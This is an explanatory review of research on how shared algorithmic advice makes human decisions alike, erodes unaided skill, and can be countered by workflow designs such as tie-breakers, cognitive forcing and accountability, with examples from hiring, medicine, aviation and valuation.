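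In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues report that 10% of the people who applied to four positions failed the screening for all four. If every position had independently rejected the average of 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have failed all four. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers. The results therefore mostly concern a looser kind of monoculture, in which one vendor supplies related models.

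Few applicants could have been rejected from many positions, because about 84% applied for only one. Just 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, did not pass the screening for any of them. But over half a million people applied more than once, and those who failed two or three screenings would also have had fewer separate chances than they thought.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies used various methods and probably different vendors. The share of fictitious applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised screening.

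That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed their applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them independently would tend to reject the same weak ones. Without a separate measure of ability, the comparison can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor and how much from differences between applicants.

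The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with hundreds of its other models. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person passed 52 of the models. But people tend to apply for similar jobs, so the researchers simulated applications to positions that had applicants in common. In this simulation, a person would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of failing every screening below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

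The pymetrics data only partly support defenders of monoculture, who say that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find. Overall, Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, close enough to pass the usual American test, under which a group's pass rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. When the researchers checked each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. They could check so many employers because one vendor held all the records, but an audit of the vendor's overall figures would have missed the problem.

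The data show how alike the recommendations were but contain much less information about the hiring managers who received them. Positions averaged about 2,400 applications each, so managers probably had little chance to disagree about the applicants who failed, though they may have disagreed a great deal about those who passed.

### When agreement breaks up

Shared advice can also prompt people to try new things. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs began to beat the best human players, professionals made better moves and played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. The new moves also became more closely associated with good play. The researchers suggest that AI encouraged players to break with tradition.

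This is good evidence that a superhuman system doesn't have to make experts unimaginative. It doesn't show that the players became less like one another, because a move can be new to Go and still be adopted by everyone who studies the same program. Go players also learn from AI between games and then play without it, against opponents who can prepare for predictable moves. By contrast, a valuer sees the estimate during every valuation and has no opponent who can take advantage of their copying it.

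Markets can also reduce agreement by making it expensive. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose one of 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents picked the same company. Agents built on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models all favoured the same one.

The favourite company couldn't carry everything, so many agents had to use their second or third choice. Its price also rose each day that demand exceeded its capacity, and some agents switched to cheaper companies that had no customer ratings. Those companies then earned ratings. The agents' initial agreement was as strong as critics of monoculture would expect, but how much of it lasted depended on the market's rules.

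Ezaki and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the concentration. Telling the agents how much capacity each company had left that day cut it by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, a measure of what they gained from the service after paying for it. Dividing the agents among the three AI suppliers made no clear difference, which fits the evidence that models from different suppliers often make similar choices. Concentration rose steeply once each agent's list included more than about ten companies, although Anthropic's agents did not follow this pattern.

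The simulation used AI agents that followed their own rankings, so it can't show how human shippers would respond to the same advice. It does suggest that shared errors are likely to persist where people get no quick feedback. When everybody chooses the same haulage company, it fills up and customers notice the same day. If a hundred doctors overlook the same kind of tumour, no price rise or queue alerts them to the mistake. The ten valuers fall in between, because a sale eventually reveals the price, but usually too late for the lender.

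### When people need to agree

Separate advice can be worse than shared advice when people's decisions have to fit together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one AI agent serving a group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings tested.

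The gap was widest when four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. As teams grew, a smaller share of their agents did anything, and nobody decided which jobs mattered most.

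In the clinic, agents had to find same-day slots for urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the single Opus 5 agent handled 84.6% of the cases successfully and the team handled 70.2%. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team missed a patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end but still hadn't made the booking.

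Both arrangements used the same underlying model, so the experiment compares ways of coordinating, not one algorithm with several. The disadvantage of separate agents could also be overcome. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the scenarios to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For the computing budget, teams of four or eight beat the single agent once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first.

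A hospital could reasonably want one system to allocate its beds, because two doctors with good reasons could still each assign the last bed to their own patient. It could also want two doctors to read the same scan separately, because the second reading is useful only if it can differ from the first. Using the same software for both jobs would help allocate beds but might spoil the second reading.

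### What nobody has measured at work

The evidence that shared advice makes people's errors more alike comes mainly from experiments and simulations. Field studies of automated advice usually record the recommendation and the final decision, but not what the person would have decided alone. Without that, researchers can't tell whether ten valuers who gave the same figure copied it from the algorithm or reached it independently.

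To measure the effect directly, an organisation would need to have several operators judge the same cases, before and after they started using a common system, and later find out the right answers. No published study of a working organisation seems to do all of this. It is also unclear how often anyone pools or compares operators' decisions, and how much weight operators give to advice in their daily work, which determines where they fall in the ten-valuer table.

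A noise audit would be a cheap first step, but it could easily mislead. If the firm audited its ten valuers before and after they adopted the model, the spread of their figures would fall by 80%, and the firm would probably call the model a success. To discover that the average had become less accurate, the firm would have to wait for the houses to sell and check whether the valuers were now wrong about the same ones.

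To fill the gap in evidence about decision subjects, researchers would need to follow the same applicants across employers that use different vendors, independently measure how well each person could do the job, and find out who was eventually hired. The pymetrics researchers had data from only the first stage of hiring, for one vendor, under an agreement that gave them access until the end of 2025. They worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

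## Do people lose the ability to judge unaided?

When every operator gets the same wrong recommendation, somebody has to recognise the mistake without the system's help. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to do that. Later experiments suggest that beginners often learn less when AI does a task for them. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is mixed, and researchers know even less about what happens when a whole profession depends on one system.

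### Why automation removes practice

In the automated plants that Bainbridge described, operators took control only when something had gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so somebody who has watched a computer do the job for years may overshoot like a beginner. That person then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are making the process swing. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

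Bainbridge thought mental skills suffer too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. When operators take over, they also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time. Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may not have been practising either.

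The automated plants of the time could cope because many of their operators had learned the job by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations of operators would not have those skills. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they fail too rarely for operators to learn from the failures.

Relying on a system can leave people unable to judge independently in three ways. A valuer may lose a sense of local prices that took years to develop. A newcomer who has always worked from the model's estimates may never develop one. Or a valuer may learn prices from the estimates and pick up the model's mistakes. Testing experienced staff before and after they start using a system can reveal a lost skill, but not a newcomer's failure to learn it. To find mistakes learned from the model, researchers have to check which mistakes people make as well as how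 many.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, switched off.

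The pilots could still handle the aircraft. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds when they flew the arrival without either aid, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be chance. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had practised it recently, and only one got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

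Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A valuer could likewise notice that the estimate looks odd but fail to work out why.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts more often strayed from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. But the pilots who daydreamed may have been worse navigators to begin with. The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

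### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of Polish endoscopists did have an earlier measurement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which was on for some days and off for others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system was installed, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months after.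 Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Changes other than the AI may also have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its colon-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why over a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

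Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, perhaps only because those centres had started with an unusually good three months. But that wouldn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, which may matter.

The results with AI are harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The lower rate could mean that reliance on AI had weakened the doctors' skills and the system made up for only part of the loss, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", the label he uses for results from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

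A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that didn't require waiting for laboratory results. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

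| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. Among the inexperienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer procedures in the final period, and the group had gained well over a year's experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

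Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested their doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore have been temporary. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but developed a habit of waiting for the system's markings. Even a temporary effect would matter for patients examined on days when the AI is off.

Timing may not be the whole explanation, though. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* compares 4,712 procedures over three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, even though the hospital used AI throughout that period. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the study covered only one hospital.

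*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes research published in 2018 by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. None of the studies above covers the effects of such long dependence.

### Learning with the answer supplied

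Beginners have no skill to lose, but they may never acquire one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software engineers completed a task using a programming library they didn't know. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on what they had learned.

According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The engineers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI system's work. The Decoder reports that engineers without the assistant ran into more errors while working, which apparently helped them understand the library.

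How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) gives quiz scores of 65% or more for engineers who asked the assistant about concepts and below 40% for those who had it write the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able to begin with and might have scored well anyway.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of learning experiments, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without the assistant, by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations,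 while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

The same review covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but left them about 0.42 standard deviations worse at working alone afterwards. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Here too, people chose what to ask for, so a stronger test would assign some people to get only hints and others only solutions.

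If the difference does come from the kind of help, that is bad news for trainees in professions that use recommendation systems. A valuation model or a hiring test normally gives trainees a finished answer without their asking for one.

### Keeping the system's mistakes

People can also learn false things from a system. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive for an invented disease if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light.

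Some people also saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. It was always wrong for samples whose cells were split 40 to 60 and right for all others. In the first experiment, 85 students with the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for 84 students without them. This showed that people followed wrong advice, but not whether they would keep making the mistake without it.

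The other two experiments, each with nearly 200 online volunteers, tested this by adding a second stage. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the system always got wrong.

| Group | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: aid, then no aid | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no aid at any point | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: aid, then no aid | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no aid, then aid | 7% | 37% |

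People who no longer had the aid still made its particular mistake several times as often as people who had never had it. They made almost no mistakes on the other samples, so they had not become worse at the task overall. They also tended to extend the system's error to new samples that had no right answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells.

In the third experiment, people who first worked alone classified these samples correctly 93% of the time, but they made as many errors as the other participants once the aid appeared. Knowing that the system was fallible did not help much either, since about 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed it making mistakes.

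Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the wrong answer from the system, or may have needed time to start looking closely again after relying on it. The second effect would probably wear off sooner, but the experiments ended too early to show whether the errors lasted. The participants were also not professionals, and nobody's health was at stake. Unlike these participants, a doctor who later learns the patient's true diagnosis has a chance to unlearn the mistake.

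Errors learned from an algorithm would do more harm than forgotten skills if many people shared them. Ten property valuers who had each forgotten a little about local prices would still make different mistakes. If they had all learned prices from the same faulty model, they would be wrong about the same houses, even after the model was switched off.

### Why asking people isn't enough

Surveys of whether AI has weakened people's skills or critical thinking are weaker evidence than any of these tests. Lenharo reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too heavily on AI. These figures don't measure how many of them have lost skills.

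People are badly placed to judge whether they have lost this ability, because they don't know how they would have done without the system, and good results with it can make them feel more capable than they are. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better while using AI than they did alone afterwards. How much people say they practise may also be a poor guide to their skill. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others on any of Casner and colleagues' simulated failures.

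Someone who reports thinking less critically while using AI may be describing a sensible choice. A property valuer who no longer puzzles over ordinary flats might say so in a survey and still be able to value them unaided. To find out, an employer would have to withhold the AI's estimate and compare the valuer's own figures with sale prices.

### When nobody works without it

If one valuer in ten stops using the model, the other nine can see what unaided judgement now looks like. But if all ten use it for everything, a decline in their skill doesn't affect any figure a client sees. They would discover it during an outage, when none of them could take over the others' work. By then, there might also be nobody left to teach newcomers how to value a house without the model.

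Much of this would happen even if each valuer used a different model, because all ten would still be out of practice. If they share one model, they could also all lose access to it on the same day, and they may all have learned the same mistakes from it.

The Polish study shows how hard it is to measure a decline in unaided skill when everyone adopts AI at about the same time. All four centres introduced it within three weeks of one another, shortly before the screening programme stopped. If two had continued without AI, the researchers could have seen whether detection fell there too.

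Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect trials of AI. A trial usually compares procedures done with and without AI during the same period. If doctors get worse at working alone because they use AI on other days, the comparison makes the AI look better than it is. In Poland, detection with AI was about three percentage points higher than in unaided procedures in the same months, but about three points lower than the unaided rate before the system arrived.

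A profession could also lose a skill without any individual getting worse, if new members never learn it. The Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and the pilots had all learned to navigate without a flight computer. Suppose careers last 30 years, people retire at a steady rate, existing members keep the skill and new members never learn to work unaided. After ten years, a third of the profession would never have had the skill, but a study that tested the same people at the start and end of that decade would have found no loss.

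Competitive programming still tests people without assistance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. It argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in what they have learned. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests which forbid AI select people who use it to support their practice over people who use it instead of practicing. Most professions test people without assistance only early in their careers, if at all.

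None of these studies tests whether the effect on unaided judgment is different when many people rely on the same algorithm. A researcher could compare regions where every hospital uses the same AI system with regions where hospitals use different systems or none, and have doctors in all of them read the same scans unaided every year. The study would need to start while some hospitals still work without AI.

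### Which skills are worth keeping

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Satellite navigation has weakened many people's ability to find their way, and most drivers accept the trade-off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors who search less closely for polyps may be putting the effort into something more useful, such as making sure the camera sees the whole colon. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

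This is a good test, but a missing system and a misleading one call for different skills. When a system is missing, the need for unaided skill depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down if that was easy and cheap. A clinic can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy for a day, so a short outage is a weak reason to keep every doctor practiced at working unaided. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its pilots must be able to navigate without the system.

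How often people need the skill also matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and the AI is unavailable for 100 of them. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 800 more patients with the AI. During the outages, a six-point loss of skill would lead them to miss adenomas in about six more patients, so the loss would clearly be worth it. But if the Polish before-and-after figures reflected the true effect of AI, doctors would find adenomas in about 300 fewer patients than before, even with the AI working. The case for accepting the loss of skill therefore depends on a measure of unaided performance from before the system was introduced.

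A misleading system is a stronger reason to keep a skill, because the work carries on as if nothing were wrong. Valuers can safely forget how to add up floor areas by hand, since they can check the total with any calculator, but they still need to judge how a cracked wall affects a price when the model has no data on subsidence and nobody else inspects the house. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the AI's markings may miss growths that the system doesn't recognise.

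How many people need to keep a skill also depends on what it is for. A profession may need only some members who stay in practice to cover an outage or train newcomers. But the person handling a case needs the skill to catch a misleading recommendation, because a practised colleague in another hospital can help only if somebody thinks to ask.

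## Can the workflow protect independent judgement?

An organisation can require a second opinion, for example whenever a doctor and an AI system disagree, rather than rely on somebody thinking to ask a colleague. Human-factors researchers would expect workflow changes like this to reduce over-reliance, and experiments partly support them. Several changes make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but some also make them less likely to accept right advice. Only a few would stop a whole profession from making the same mistake.

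### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

An operator who sees an AI system's advice has to decide whether to trust it, and most people do this badly. Berger and colleagues tested a workflow that avoids this problem, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore always chosen the final answer.

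Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. With pH for a person's accuracy and pA for the AI's, the accuracy of the final answer is:

pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)·pH + (1 − pH)·pA·pH = 0.6375 + 0.0844 + 0.1594 = 0.881

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person also reaches the right answer. The formula resembles the one for taking advice, except that the second person's fresh judgement replaces the operator's decision whether to change their mind.

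The method is right 88.1% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 32.5% of cases, and a second person is needed only then, so each decision takes 1.325 people on average. A majority vote among three such people would be right 84.4% of the time and take 2.375 people per decision, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed. But if the AI is right more than 90% of the time, the method is less accurate than the AI alone. For example, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the method is right 91.9% of the time.

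Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether a defendant would be rearrested. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When the AI was right, the method did better than showing people its advice, because it used correct answers that people would otherwise have ignored. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers, who hadn't seen it, reached the same answer 71% of the time. On the 77% of cases the AI got right, final accuracy was about 10 points higher than with advice. When the AI was wrong, the method did worse. People rejected wrong advice that contradicted them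 80% of the time, but tie-breakers avoided the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, and final accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was about 12 points lower than with advice.

If everyone's errors were independent, tie-breakers would do equally well whether or not the AI was right. The gap between 71% and 47% suggests that cases which mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. Using those two rates in the example lowers accuracy from 88.1% to 84.1%. That is still better than the 80% people would reach if they responded to advice as they did in the datasets, but slightly worse than the AI alone.

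Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found a similar pattern in six datasets. In all six, the method was more accurate than a vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It suits organisations that want a person to approve every decision, whether for legal reasons or because they don't fully trust the AI.

In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate people gained 8 points more from the method than from AI advice, and the most accurate gained 1.9 points more. But people whose tie-breaker was one of the least accurate did worse than they would have with AI advice, so Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for the disputed cases.

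### What happens when real people break the ties

Both studies recombined answers that people had already given, so no tie-breaker knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. British breast screening gives a better idea of how people behave when they do know. Two people normally read each mammogram, and others arbitrate if the two disagree. Some centres also arbitrate when both want to call the woman back for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it.

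The AI halved human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five readings. Accuracy hardly changed. The process with AI caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, counting cancers found up to 39 months later.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed by the next round of screening. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the women whose cancers emerged later, but after arbitration only 8% or 9% of them were still due for a recall. The arbitrators had some good reasons to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check. Even so, real arbitrators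 may reject some of the correct answers that the method is supposed to preserve.

An AI system in double reading can serve as an independent reader, but *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, also describes systems that determine how many people will read a scan and systems that mark the image for a human reader. These marks let the AI influence the reader from the start.

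Telling people where an earlier opinion came from may help them correct its errors. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to review first readings by either an AI system or another radiologist. Their error-correction rate was 19.1% when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a radiologist did), because the AI raised more false alarms and the radiologists didn't catch them all.

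Separate judgement followed by a tie-break may not stop people who share an AI from making the same mistakes. In the example with people who are right 75% of the time, a wrong answer from the AI becomes the final decision about 40% of the time if people respond to advice as they did in the ten datasets. If they judge separately and tie-breakers avoid the AI's mistake 47% of the time, that rises to about 65%. Ten hospitals that shared an AI could therefore each make fewer mistakes overall but repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

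The method has another advantage for a profession that shares an algorithm, because it records what people thought before the AI could influence them. Most workplaces have no such record. A hospital could use it to check whether its doctors' unaided judgement was getting worse or becoming more like the AI's. The doctors would also keep practising making judgements without the AI.

### Making people think before they accept

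If a second person is too expensive, an organisation can ask the operator to slow down. Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick acceptance "cognitive forcing". The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where these steps include checklists and pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some people chose before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

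| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become more sceptical of all its suggestions, whether right or wrong.

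The three versions did about equally well, so having people commit to an answer wasn't clearly better than making them wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An employer who chose software by staff preference could easily pick the version that misled staff most.

People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence using AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations. The designs worked particularly badly for people who dislike mental effort, who may be the people an employer most wants to slow down.

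The questions people have to consider may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that asking people writing with AI to examine the assumptions in its plan reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load. A workflow could similarly require valuers to list the model's assumptions about a house, such as sound foundations, before signing. That would take longer than clicking "accept", and even a 30-second wait per claim adds half an hour a day for a caseworker with 60 claims. If the daily quota stays the same, the caseworker will have half an hour less for reading.

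### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations take less of the operator's time, but they often don't help people spot bad reasoning. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out. A list of the three sales behind an estimate might therefore help a valuer who can look them up, while a chart of how the model weighs 40 features probably wouldn't.

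People may also treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Everyone answered first and then saw AI advice, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw an explanation with the advice.

People who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result. People with either attitude more often abandoned right answers for wrong advice. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent accepted less wrong advice, but the opposite effect through trust and responsibility was larger. This fits the idea that explanations can lead people to accept more wrong advice,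 although the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the attitudes in a survey after the task, and seeing an explanation was only weakly related to accepting wrong advice.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that both very technical and very simple ones can encourage misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They think getting people to verify the advice is more promising. Berger and colleagues also compared their tie-break method with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations. The method was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved the fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and the tie-breakers had little to contribute.

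Confidence scores can help operators decide which cases to check more closely. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which showing the model's confidence helped people match their trust to its ability. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, however, telling people when the AI was uncertain did no better than an explanation alone. A score also can't account for factors missing from the model's data. The model that has no data on subsidence could report 95% confidence in its estimate of $460,000, and that score would discourage the valuer from inspecting the house.

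### Accountability for accuracy

People check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Holding them accountable only for their response time or for tracking a target didn't have the same benefit. If an agency judges caseworkers by how many claims they process, they may therefore work quickly without checking carefully.

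In the same group's earlier study of professional pilots, however, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious to begin with.

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision. The person they answer to must also be well informed and care about accuracy, and they must not know that person's opinion. If they know it, they tend to adopt it. An operator whose manager bought the system may assume the manager wants people to follow it. The manager could reduce this pressure by picking decisions at random and asking for the reasons behind them, whether the operator accepted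 or overrode the recommendation.

These reviews take up staff time and may make people too defensive. A doctor who fears having to justify a missed diagnosis could order tests that the patient doesn't need.

### Practice with failures and planted cases

Letting people experience a system's mistakes is more effective than warning them that it makes mistakes. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The researchers cautioned that this might not prevent complacency completely.

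The effect of training may fade if the system then works perfectly for months. Airports deal with a similar problem by planting test cases in everyday work. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

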